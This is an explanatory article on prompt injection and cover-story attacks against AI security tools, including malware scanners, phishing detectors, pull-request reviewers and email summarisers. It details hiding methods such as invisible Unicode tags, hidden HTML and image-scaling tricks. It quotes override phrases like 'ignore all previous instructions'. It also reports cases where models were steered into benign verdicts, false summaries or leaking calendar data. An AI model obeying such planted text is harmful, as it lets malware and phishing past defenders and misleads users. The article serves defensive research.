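# Hidden instructions and ambiguous text as attacks on AI-based security systems

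## How AI security tools read material written by attackers

An AI security tool uses a language model to help judge whether a file, web page, message, code change or recorded event is dangerous. Security teams use such tools because they receive far more suspicious material than people can read. VirusTotal, a service that checks files for signs of malware, receives more than two million samples a day. Even at large operations, people used to closely study fewer than 1% of new files, according to *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025). A language model can do some of this work and explain its reasons in plain English.

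The author of a malicious program chooses the names and messages inside it, and the builder of a fake login page writes every line of the page. The security tool's model reads these words to decide whether to raise an alarm, so an attacker can add text whose only purpose is to change the model's output. The added text need not change what the program does, and the attacker needs no access to the model or to the defender's computers.

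### The tools and what they read

Malware triage is a quick first sorting of suspicious files that decides which ones get further attention. VirusTotal's tool, Code Insight, started in early 2023 with scripts under 25 kilobytes. It expanded to office documents, PDFs and browser extensions as its underlying model, Google's Gemini, became able to take in more text, and it now also covers compiled programs.

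Phishing detectors look for web pages that imitate a bank or an email provider in order to collect passwords. Newer detectors typically give an AI model the page's address, its HTML source code and a screenshot. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) explains that the model can then work out which brand the page imitates without a stored list of logos. For email, Microsoft sells an agent that sorts the messages employees report as phishing into real threats and false alarms.

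Code review and package scanning protect the software supply chain. Programmers build on packages, which are ready-made code from public registries such as npm and PyPI, and they accept proposed changes ("pull requests") from colleagues and strangers. Either can contain malicious code. The monitoring company Datadog uses BewAIre, a system built on a language model, to read every pull request in its repositories as it comes in, nearly 10,000 a week. BewAIre labels each change benign or malicious and gives a reason. Datadog later extended it to whole packages, and it now checks npm and PyPI for updates every ten minutes.

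A security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for intrusions, analyses logs, which are records of events such as logins, web requests and network lookups. A model may label each event, summarise an incident or recommend a response. Attackers can put text in front of the model with almost no effort. A web server logs the address a visitor requests and the browser name sent with the request, and the visitor controls both. The record of a failed login includes whatever username the intruder typed. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that one request can carry both the intrusion attempt and the text meant to hide it.

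### One file, from arrival to action

An AI model can't simply read a suspicious program. A compiled program consists of machine code, and a full translation into readable form often exceeds the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. An ordinary program therefore extracts the informative parts first. For Apple software, VirusTotal extracts the points where execution begins, the important functions that the program uses from the operating system or provides to other programs, relevant strings of readable text, and summaries of selected functions. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a similar pipeline for Windows and Linux files that writes each file's metadata, sections, imported functions and readable strings into JSON, a common format for labelled data.

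This selection helps the attacker because a sentence that makes up a tiny fraction of a large program can make up a noticeable part of the extract. Some items in the extract are also easier to fake than others. A program that records keystrokes has to call some operating-system function that delivers them, and hiding that call takes work, whereas the attacker can put anything in the field for the company name.

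Next the tool assembles a prompt. It begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and the extract follows. A shortened, invented example:

```
You assist malware analysts. Judge the file described below.
Reply with a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 1, and your reasons.

File description:
{
  "imports": [keyboard hook, clipboard access, network connection],
  "company_name": "(any text the file's author likes)",
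  "build_date":   "(any date the file's author likes)",
  "strings":      ["(any text the file's author likes)", ...]
}
```

A person sees two documents here, an assignment and an exhibit, but the model receives both as one sequence of tokens. The heading "File description", the brackets and the quotation marks are also tokens, and an attacker can imitate them. Developers mark off the operator's part and train models to give it priority, but these measures only make some outputs more likely than others. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the step that extracts text and passes it to a model as a new target for malware authors, who have always tried to frustrate code analysis as well. The samples Fetterman tracks for the security group Cisco Talos go back to January 2025.

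The model then produces the verdict, which is the tool's output label. In the pipeline of Choi and colleagues, the label is benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown, with a confidence value and a short explanation. Such verdicts can be useful. On 18 October 2025, VirusTotal ran Code Insight on 9,981 Apple programs that were new to VirusTotal, using only the files themselves. The tool labelled 164 of them malicious, while more than 70 conventional antivirus engines together flagged 67. Manual analysis confirmed several pieces of malware that no engine had caught, and Microsoft corrected 30 of its own false alarms. Code Insight also made mistakes, for instance over a harmless component of a programming tool. These results come from the tool's makers, who give no overall error rate.

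The action that follows the verdict matters most to an attacker. Microsoft says its triage agent marks alerts it judges to be false alarms as false positives and resolves them. If the agent finds a real threat, the incident stays open for an analyst. Datadog's system also treats the two verdicts differently. A cheap model checks every change, and a benign verdict ends the process. Only flagged changes reach an analysis agent, a stronger model that uses tools to investigate, for example by inspecting the contributor's history. If the final verdict is malicious, the system raises an alert and the incident response team opens a case.

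Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues report in *From single pull requests to full software packages* that the two-stage design raised accuracy on 690 test changes from 97.4% to 99.86%, mainly because false alarms fell from 17 to none. The one remaining error must be a harmful change that the tool let through. The design can't do much about such errors, since the stronger model never checks what the cheaper one has cleared. Datadog's engineers say they made the cheaper model more likely to flag changes for this reason. In both companies' systems, people look hardest at the items the model labels dangerous, so an attacker who gets the model to label something benign has usually got past human review as well.

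### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The general weakness is older than these tools. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was asked to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore those directions and print something else, and GPT-3 followed it. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and explained that the attack works because developers build prompts by joining their own instructions to whatever text comes in from outside.

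In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the system, as Goodside did. Indirect prompt injection means planting text in material that a model will later read, to change what the model does or concludes. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), which showed that instructions on a web page, invisible to human visitors, could steer the GPT-4 version of Microsoft's Bing Chat. The paper listed data theft, fraud, false summaries and loss of service among the possible consequences. It already mentioned emails processed by an automated spam detector as a delivery route.

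Attacks on AI security tools are nearly always indirect. The attacker writes a file or sends a web request, and the defender's own pipeline passes the text to the model. The attacker doesn't see the system prompt or converse with the model, but can sometimes see how a tool responds, since anyone can submit a file to a public scanner and read the result.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, a well-known flaw in web software. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A vulnerable program builds a query by joining a fixed command to the name that a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it, and in Willison's example it deletes the whole table of users. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's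 text separately, so the database engine never treats that text as a command.

Willison hoped language models could have a similar separation, with one input for instructions and another for data. He soon learned that a variant of GPT-3 already took the two separately and still followed planted instructions. Four days after his first post, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought the problem would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to fix with the architecture language models had at the time.

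The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly changed its mind. In about 2023 it had suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). On 8 December 2025, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so engineers can enforce the difference, but a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. It has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, so every defence that marks or ranks the parts of a prompt tries to impose the developer's distinction on it.

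David C worries that an engineer who thinks of SQL injection will look for the one correct fix, install something that resembles it and assume the problem is solved. He prefers to see the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage through conventional safeguards around the model. A language model may therefore be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

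David C bases this argument on how the models work, and claims only "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. The argument doesn't establish how often a given trick works on a given model. A model may ignore nearly every planted instruction and still offer no guarantee that it will ignore the next one, which matters when an attacker can try many times.

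### Is it an order, and is it true?

For security tools, the comparison with SQL is misleading in another way that the NCSC's article doesn't discuss. A parameterised query prevents a database from treating text as a command, but it doesn't check whether the text is true. Entering a false date of birth, for example, isn't considered an injection, and the database will store it just as it would a correct one.

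An AI security tool faces both problems. It may be unclear whether a text is an instruction to the model or part of the evidence, and attackers exploit this when they put a sentence inside a program that orders the model to return a benign verdict. The content of the evidence can also be ambiguous. For example, a sentence may describe the program as the self-test of a well-known security product. It gives no order, and an analyst would want to have this information if it were true. Planted text that offers an innocent explanation for suspicious evidence is a cover story.

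Choi and colleagues took 35 malicious Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly called malicious and inserted either explicit orders to override the model's instructions or a coherent cover story. The orders changed none of the verdicts to benign, while the cover story changed 30. The sample is small and covers only one model, which Google has since replaced. Still, the model accepted false claims even though it ignored planted commands. Perfect separation of instructions from data would not have helped, because the model already treated the cover story as data. It needed provenance, a record of where each piece of evidence came from and who could have written it, so that the tool could treat a verified digital signature differently from a line of text that merely names a vendor.

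In real attacks, the line between a false claim and an instruction isn't always clear. A log entry may contain a forged note in which an administrator declares the event approved. The note is a false claim, but the model might also treat it as an instruction because it appears to come from an administrator. Koide and colleagues classify a page's claim that it serves security training as prompt injection, though such a claim may contain no instruction. The distinction matters because the defenses differ. A model trained to ignore commands in its evidence can still accept a false label, and checking a vendor's name against a certificate does little to stop the model from following a command.

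### What the attacker wants from the tool

The attacker's simplest aim is to make the tool classify something dangerous as benign. A smaller error may be enough, because a file rated suspicious instead of malicious moves down the analysts' queue, which gives the attacker more time.

An attacker can sometimes succeed by preventing the model from giving a usable verdict. In a provoked refusal, planted text on a forbidden subject can lead the model to decline the whole task, or can set off a guardrail, a safety layer that blocks input or output on such subjects. Other text makes the model answer in a format the next program can't read, or keeps it working until it uses up its token allowance. In several of the cases that Koide and colleagues examined, the model's explanation still mentioned signs of phishing, but its structured answer was unusable. The attacker's gain depends on how the operator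 handles failures. If the pipeline lets unjudged items through, the effect is the same as a benign verdict, but if it sends pages with unreadable answers to a person, the attack takes up the defender's time.

A subtler attack makthe tool produce a misleading report. Tools that summarise incidents can leave out the decisive line, or describe a break-in as routine traffic, without labelling it "benign". The person who reads the summary then misjudges the incident.

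The last aim is to make the model take a harmful action, which is possible only where the model controls tools. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that on 27 February 2026 someone opened two issues in a public Datadog repository with instructions for the model that assigns incoming issues to teams. One instruction was to relabel every open issue. The model, Anthropic's Claude, noted the attempt and did its normal job.

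### Attack success rates

Researchers usually summarize such experiments with an attack success rate, the share of attacked items on which the attacker gets the intended result. Because attackers have different goals, researchers define success separately for each study.

Koide and colleagues gave each model phishing pages with planted text and asked for a reply that said whether the page was phishing. They write $y_i$ for the answer on page $i$, which can be true, false or missing, and define

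$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,y_i \neq \text{true}\,].$$

The formula counts every page on which the tool failed to return "true" and divides by the number of pages $N$. Refusals and garbled replies count as successes for the attacker because they also break an automated pipeline. Choi and colleagues report a strict rate, which counts only files whose verdict changes from malicious to benign, and a soft rate, which counts any change away from malicious, including to "unknown".

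Different definitions of attack success can produce very different rates from the same results. Suppose a tool reads 100 phishing pages with planted text, calls 30 of them harmless, refuses to answer on 40 and correctly flags the other 30. The attack succeeds 70% of the time by the definition of Koide and colleagues, which counts refusals, but 30% of the time if only benign verdicts count. If the operator then relaxes an oversensitive guardrail and the tool correctly flags the 40 refused pages, the first rate falls to 30% and the second doesn't change. Two teams could therefore disagree about whether the change helped, even though both counted correctly.

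The gap is just as wide in real data. Pandey and Bhujang tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on malicious log entries containing planted text that imitated the end of the log and a finished judgment. Each row below compares two ways of scoring the same set of outputs.

| Study and task | Model | Narrow measure | Broad measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang, log summaries | gpt-4o-mini | 0% (explicit benign label) | 96% (attack omitted, played down or judged benign) |
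| Choi and colleagues, Windows malware | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% (benign) | 88.6% (anything but malicious) |
| Choi and colleagues, Windows malware | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0% (benign) | 71.4% (anything but malicious) |
| Choi and colleagues, Windows malware | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% (benign) | 42.9% (anything but malicious) |

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 look immune by the narrow measure but not by the broad one. The broad figures may overstate the attack's effect, however. Choi and colleagues tested all three models on the same 35 files, which they chose because Gemini had called the untouched versions malicious. If GPT-5.5 Pro already rated an untouched file as merely suspicious, that file would count as a success against it, so the 71.4% may include some ordinary caution that the attack didn't cause.

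In research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot produce forbidden content, a refusal means that the attack failed, but in a phishing detector a refusal may be just what the attacker wanted. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on jailbreak testing, 14 of which searched the replies for phrases of refusal and counted any reply without one as a success. Results also depend on the choice of judge. When Wan and colleagues applied different automatic judges to the same 520 replies from Llama 3, one gave a success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%. Most of the replies that the second judge wrongly counted as successes were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

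Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates support a conclusion about which system is safer only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each measures its own quantity accurately. In their medical example, a higher two-year survival rate on a new treatment than three-year survival rate on the old one would be no reason to prefer the new treatment, however large the trial. Similarly, a rate that includes refusals can't be compared directly with one that leaves them out, whatever the sample size. A reader can compare them only if the studies report benign verdicts, refusals and unusable replies separately, so that both rates can be recalculated by the same rule. Even then, studies should also report the rate of false alarms on harmless material, because a tool that calls everything malicious has an attack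 success rate of zero.

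## Instructions hidden in web pages, emails and files

Someone who builds a phishing page has to deceive both a victim and a detector. A sentence saying that the page belongs to a security training course might sway the detector, but it would also warn the victim. The attacker therefore wants to put the text where the model will read it but the victim won't notice it. Koide and colleagues call this difference between what a person and a model perceive "perceptual asymmetry".

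The gap exists because a web page or an email arrives in a different form from the one people see. A browser receives HTML source code, works out which parts to display, applies the styling and draws the result. An AI security tool can read the source as it arrived, the page's structure after its scripts have run, or a screenshot. A hidden sentence works only if it is still present in the version the tool reads.

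### Which step exposes the text, and which removes it

| Carrier | Why a person misses it | Step that exposes it to the model | Step that can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comments and scripts | Browsers don't draw them | Passing on the page's source | Deleting them, or keeping only displayed text |
| Metadata, such as titles and descriptions | Browser tabs cut off long titles and never show descriptions | Passing on the source, or using metadata as a summary | Dropping or shortening these fields |
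| Undisplayed elements | The styling hides them or moves them off the screen | Extracting text without applying the styling | Rendering the page and keeping what shows |
| Tiny or near-background text | The browser draws it, but it doesn't stand out | Passing on the source, or a screenshot that the model reads well | Checking size and contrast |
| An email's plain-text version | The mail program shows the HTML version | Reading the plain-text version | Reading the version the recipient sees |
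| Invisible Unicode characters | Fonts draw nothing for them | Passing on the raw characters | Stripping them, or reading text from a screenshot |
| Images that change when resized | The text is illegible at full size | Shrinking the image | Limiting upload size so that no shrinking is necessary |
| Web addresses | Few people read them closely | Passing on the address | None, since the detector needs the address |

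Rendering the page and keeping only the visible text would eliminate several of these carriers at once. But it would also discard evidence in the source, such as scripts, which can reveal where a login form sends the password. Hidden elements aren't suspicious in themselves, since ordinary sites hide menus and dialogue boxes until someone clicks.

Attackers can also put an imitation of the end of the page inside a comment. A browser follows strict rules about where a comment ends, but a model reads more loosely and may treat the text after the imitation as coming from the tool's operator. Metadata is attractive to attackers because models tend to treat a title or description as a reliable summary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler found live pages with instructions off-screen and in JSON-LD, a metadata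 format written for machines. The pages targeted AI agents rather than security tools, and one had instructions for any agent working on a coding task to buy a fake $3 licence key.

### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every written character, includes a little-used block of "tag" characters that mirrors the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Most fonts don't display them, but Microsoft (2026) explains that a model that receives the raw text can still decode them as ordinary letters. Hiding text this way is known as ASCII smuggling. In September 2025, the security company FireTail reported to Google that these characters could carry instructions to its Gemini assistant. According to BeyondMachines, Google classed this as social engineering and declined to fix it.

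A program can strip these characters before any other step, or flag them, because ordinary mail almost never contains them. Microsoft's first detection rule matched every tag character, so it kept catching legitimate messages that contained the emoji flags of England, Scotland or Wales, which are built from tag characters. After Microsoft excluded those emojis, most of the remaining hits came from mail gateways and from researchers testing the technique.

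Stripping one block of characters isn't enough, however. *Sneaky Bits*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, shows that any data can be encoded with just two invisible characters. This version is clumsier because the attacker may have to tell the model how to decode the message. A more general remedy is optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from a picture of the rendered message. Invisible characters don't appear in the picture, so they can't get through, whatever their code points.

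### Images that change when they shrink

AI systems often shrink large images before the model receives them. The algorithm computes each new pixel from a group of old ones, some of which count more than others. In the simplest method, shrinking an image to a quarter of its width and height keeps one pixel in sixteen and ignores the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels count can make an image that looks harmless at full size but shows legible text once shrunk. TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* traces the idea to a 2020 paper from TU Braunschweig in Germany.

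Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated the attack on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on the AI service Genspark. In Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant, an uploaded image caused the model to email the user's calendar data to the attacker. This depended on a setting that approved every tool call without asking the user. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the original image while the model received a scaled-down version.

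The attack has to match the algorithm that shrinks the image, and even the software library, so Trail of Bits first sent test patterns through each system to identify both. It didn't test any AI security tools. A phishing detector that shrinks its screenshots has the same weakness, but the attacker would also have to predict the screenshot's size and the image's position in it.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If a system must shrink images, it should show the user exactly what the model receives. An automated detector has no user to show, so the nearest equivalent is to run any search for hidden text on the resized image. Other conversions may need the same care. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 talk at Black Hat Europe, extended the attack to audio processing and to dithering, which represents an image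 with fewer colours.

### A test on 2,000 phishing pages

Koide and colleagues measured how well hidden text works against phishing detection. They built imitation login pages for ten brands, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, and wrote 25 messages to insert in them. Each test page had one message in one of eight locations, and covering every combination of brand, message and location took 2,000 pages. The locations were the description, the title, an HTML comment, a script comment, faint text at the top, an invisible element at the bottom, a transparent graphic and tiny text in the footer.

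The team gave each page's source, screenshot and web address to four models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 Fast with reasoning switched off, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They used three modes. The first used a standard prompt that asked only whether the page was phishing. The second used an advanced prompt, from the team's earlier work, that added detailed instructions for inspecting the domain, appearance and source. The third used InjectDefuser, the defence the paper proposes.

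Without planted text, every model classified all ten pages as phishing in every mode, in all five trials. With planted text and the standard prompt, the attack succeeded on 39.9% of pages for GPT-5, 64.7% for Gemma 3, 65.1% for Grok 4 Fast and 84.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. These rates include refusals and unusable replies. One planted message asked the model to answer as a police dog, and GPT-5 answered "Woof" where the program expected true or false. Its explanation, in dog language, still included the fact that the domain wasn't Microsoft's.

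More detailed instructions didn't reliably help. The advanced prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 10.1% but raised Grok 4 Fast's to 76.2%.

Koide and colleagues consider the test conservative because the brands are famous and the pages sat at random, meaningless domains, both of which make phishing easier to spot. But the pages' links and scripts were harmless dummies, which makes an innocent explanation more believable and may have made the phishing harder to spot. In one published reply, GPT-5 listed harmless links and scripts among its reasons for calling the page safe, though it may only have been repeating the planted text.

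### Which messages and locations worked

Innocent pretexts, such as a claim that the page was a university research project or a security company's demonstration, worked best across the models. With the standard prompt, they succeeded on 58.3% of pages for GPT-5 and 97.3% for Grok 4 Fast. Messages that gave the model a different role, such as an elderly person with little knowledge of computers, were also effective. The remaining messages were meant to provoke refusals, break the output format or overload the model with work.

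The ranking rests on fewer independent trials than the 2,000 pages suggest. Success rates for the most and least affected brands usually differed by 11 to 17 percentage points. The team also calculated Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect link. With two possible outcomes it reduces to

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N}},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the results for the brands depart from equal success rates and $N$ is the 2,000 pages. The values were about 0.10 to 0.15, which is small. The ten brands therefore served mostly as repetitions of the same 25 messages. Only five of these were innocent pretexts and only three were flooding messages, so other wordings could change the order, especially among the weaker techniques.

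Instructions placed in comments, scripts, metadata and undisplayed elements generally worked better than those in text the browser renders. The success of faint text and text in graphics varied more with the model. Koide and colleagues think that some models were protected because they read images poorly, and that stronger models were better able to read the faint text. If so, improving a detector's ability to read images so that it recognises fake logos would also expose it to more hidden messages.

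The main test can't isolate this effect, because the models received the source code along with the screenshot and could have found faint text in either. A smaller test comes closer, using screenshots of 40 pages with faint text and two simpler tasks that existing phishing detectors perform. When asked whether the page requested login details, GPT-5 failed on eight pages, Llama 4 on ten, Grok 4 Fast on three and Gemma 3 on one. When asked to name the brand, GPT-5 failed on five and Gemma 3 on one. Gemma 3 was the smallest of the four, which fits the explanation, but 40 pages and four models are weak evidence. Gemma 3 also resisted every message in the next test, which didn't involve reading images.

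For that test, the researchers put five short messages into four parts of the web address, such as the subdomain or the path, and left the pages unchanged. With the standard prompt, GPT-5 failed on 20.0% of the 200 addresses, Grok 4 Fast on 33.5%, Llama 4 on 22.0% and Gemma 3 on none. An address has little room for text, but a detector can't ignore the address, because the domain is some of the best evidence of phishing.

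The team also took 25 real phishing pages that the scanning service urlscan.io had seen on a single day. All four models recognised the untouched pages as phishing in all three modes. The researchers then planted three kinds of message (innocent pretexts, false roles and flooding) in three kinds of location, which gave 225 altered pages. With the standard prompt, the attacks fooled GPT-5 on 52.0% of these pages and Llama 4 on 77.8%, so the weakness extends to real pages. GPT-5's figure was higher than on the dummy pages, but this test used a different mix of messages and locations, so the difference doesn't show that real pages are easier to disguise.

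The researchers planted the messages themselves in real phishing pages. They searched for phishing sites whose creators had planted such messages to mislead AI detectors, but found no clear examples. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, has since reported a related case, a live web page with hidden text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

### InjectDefuser

InjectDefuser leaves the hidden text in place and tries to make it less effective. It encloses the page's source between markers with an unpredictable identifier, so an attacker can't easily forge the end marker. The system prompt tells the model to treat everything between the markers as untrusted, and the model receives the web address already split into its parts. The tool also guesses the brand from the title and metadata, looks up the brand's genuine domains in a stored list and adds them to the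 prompt. A program then checks that the model's reply has the required fields and data types. It repairs small errors and treats large ones as possible manipulation.

The table gives the share of pages on which the attack succeeded and, in the last four rows, the share of harmless sites that the detector called phishing.

| Test | Model | Standard prompt | Advanced prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
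| 2,000 imitation pages | GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| | Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |
| 200 web addresses | GPT-5 | 20.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| | Grok 4 Fast | 33.5% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 22.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 225 altered real pages | GPT-5 | 52.0% | 20.9% | 8.9% |
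| | Grok 4 Fast | 70.2% | 43.6% | 25.8% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 62.2% | 48.0% |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 67.1% | 45.3% | 20.4% |
| 250 harmless sites (false alarms) | GPT-5 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| | Grok 4 Fast | 5.2% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 6.5% | 7.6% | 25.2% |

With InjectDefuser, only five of the 2,000 attacks on imitation pages still worked against GPT-5, as did 20 of the 225 on altered real pages. Llama 4 Maverick still failed on most imitation pages even with InjectDefuser. In one case, the defence did worse than the advanced prompt. Grok 4 Fast failed on 8.0% of the altered web addresses with InjectDefuser and 2.0% with the prompt.

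Gemma 3 improved with InjectDefuser, but it also called a quarter of the harmless sites phishing. These sites were a random sample from the bottom tenth of a list of the million most popular domains, so the models were unlikely to know them. A tool that used Gemma 3 with InjectDefuser to check 10,000 such sites a day would raise about 2,500 false alarms, compared with about 650 using the standard prompt. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast did not have this problem. With GPT-5, the defence's own processing took only about 3 of the 15 seconds that each site needed.

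The 0.3% may also make the defence look stronger than it is, because the system prompt warns the model about "research", "education" and "demo" pretexts and about changes of role or format, and the test messages are largely of these kinds. The study didn't include adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the text to the defence. An attacker who has read the published prompt could choose a pretext that it doesn't name.

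### Hidden text aimed at email filters

Email gives attackers another place to hide instructions, because a message often contains two versions of its text, one in HTML and one in plain text, and the mail program shows only one. In TechRepublic's *Are Your AI Assistants Under Attack?*, Daniel Rapp of the email security company Proofpoint describes recent attacks in which the two versions were completely different.

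Much of the hidden text in phishing emails contains no instructions. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes more than a million emails, sent since April 2026, that promised expiring rewards and gift cards. They also contained invisible stories and project notes with words such as "puppy" and "book". This old technique, called text salting, dilutes the suspicious words so that a filter rates the message as less suspicious. Barracuda, which sells email protection, says that attackers increasingly use it against filters based on language models too. Its figure counts emails that it detected, so it doesn't show how often the technique fooled such filters.

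Microsoft found an even larger campaign with a rule it had written to catch invisible instructions to AI models in email. The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026, more than 1.3 million the next day, and 2.37 million at the peak on 26 February. Microsoft's researchers found no instructions in a sample of these messages. The senders had put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding", which looked normal to the recipient but no longer matched a filter's list of keywords. The character could also make a language-based classifier split the word into unfamiliar tokens. Microsoft says other signals, such as the sender's reputation, were enough to flag over 99% of the messages. The number of emails with invisible characters is therefore a poor estimate of the number of prompt injections.

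Some messages contain instructions for the filter. In August 2025 a phishing campaign told Gmail users that their passwords were about to expire. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) reports that the emails also carried hidden text, apparently meant for automated security analysis. According to *promptbait* (2025), this text was in the plain-text version and was written to make the model produce long chains of reasoning instead of a phishing verdict.

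### Hidden text aimed at the recipient's assistant

Other emails target the assistant that summarises the recipient's inbox after the filter has let the message through. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a sample that Barracuda published on 7 October 2026. It looked like internal correspondence, came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score. The visible part offered an attachment and its password; password protection makes it hard for a scanner to look inside. The hidden part could lead an assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent, so that a recipient who had ignored it might go back and open it. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details.

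Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. The attacker hoped people would trust their own assistant more than a stranger's email, but the coverage gives no evidence that any assistant obeyed or that anyone lost money. Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that whether the hidden text reaches the model depends on how the assistant extracts the email's content.

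For a laboratory test described in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney built a simple summariser for the security company Forcepoint with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The test email displayed 537 characters, but the program sent the model 1,009, including 472 characters of planted text in white, size-zero type. All ten summaries gave the false invoice amount and meeting date from the planted text, left out the real deadline and didn't mention any conflict. Ten summaries of the clean email contained none of the false details.

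The program had copied the text out of the HTML without checking whether a reader could see it, then joined it to the email's headers in a single prompt. Gibney's write-up describes this setup as the most vulnerable way to build such a system. The test used one message and one model, with randomness set to zero, so the ten runs were close to repeats of a single trial. ReversingLabs, another security company, reports Gibney as saying the test proves the attack works reliably in production conditions, but the write-up doesn't support this. Commercial assistants have had the same weakness, though. iTnews' *Google Gemini for Workspace vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* describes a demonstration in which white text on a white background made Gemini add a fake security warning to its summary of an email.

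The filter and the assistant need separate protection. If the filter strips hidden text from its own copy of a message but delivers the original, the assistant still receives the hidden text. Either the mail system has to remove that text before delivery, or the assistant has to exclude it when extracting text from the message.

Steve Wilson, who co-chairs a project on AI security at the non-profit OWASP, told ReversingLabs that defenders can start by asking why an email contains so much text that its recipient can't see, which is easier than deciding whether a sentence is a malicious prompt. Such a check would catch Gibney's email, where nearly half the text was invisible, as well as salted emails that contain no instructions. It has to allow for text that legitimate senders hide, and attackers will keep looking for encodings that it doesn't cover. It also misses visible text that people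 don't read, such as a false notice in the small print at the foot of a page.

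## False commands and forged authority

Planted text must change the model's output for the attack to work. The most direct way is an override, a command to drop the assigned task and do something else. Forged authority is text that falsely appears to come from someone the model should obey or trust, such as an administrator. A forged boundary imitates the markers that show where the evidence begins and ends, so that the text after it seems to be outside the evidence. Malware authors have tried all three methods, but finding such text in a sample doesn't show whether the attack worked.

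### Commands to drop the task

An override exploits the most basic part of a chatbot's training, which is to carry out instructions. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that early models never learned how to choose between conflicting instructions. A command inside a file could therefore compete with the operator's prompt. Developers have since trained models to rank the operator above the user, and the user above anything a tool returns.

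*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a model trained this way may resist an override. The model may recognise that the text is evidence and ignore any command in it, however worded. Or it may only recognise a familiar attack, in which case a new wording can still succeed. The paper argues that current models mostly rely on recognising familiar attacks. "Ignore all previous instructions" is probably the most familiar wording, so a model that resists it may still obey a less familiar one.

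The Skynet prototype used almost exactly that wording. Someone in the Netherlands uploaded this Windows program to VirusTotal in early June 2025. It looked unfinished. For example, it read files that can contain login keys but printed them on the screen instead of sending them anywhere. It also placed a message in memory that told an AI model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED" if it understood. In Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the security company's analysts gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the message and continued the analysis.

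This was an informal test on two models. Another weakness of the message was its request for a confirmation, like one a person might make in a chat window. A security tool that requires a label and a confidence value in fixed fields might have rejected the reply even if the model had followed the instruction.

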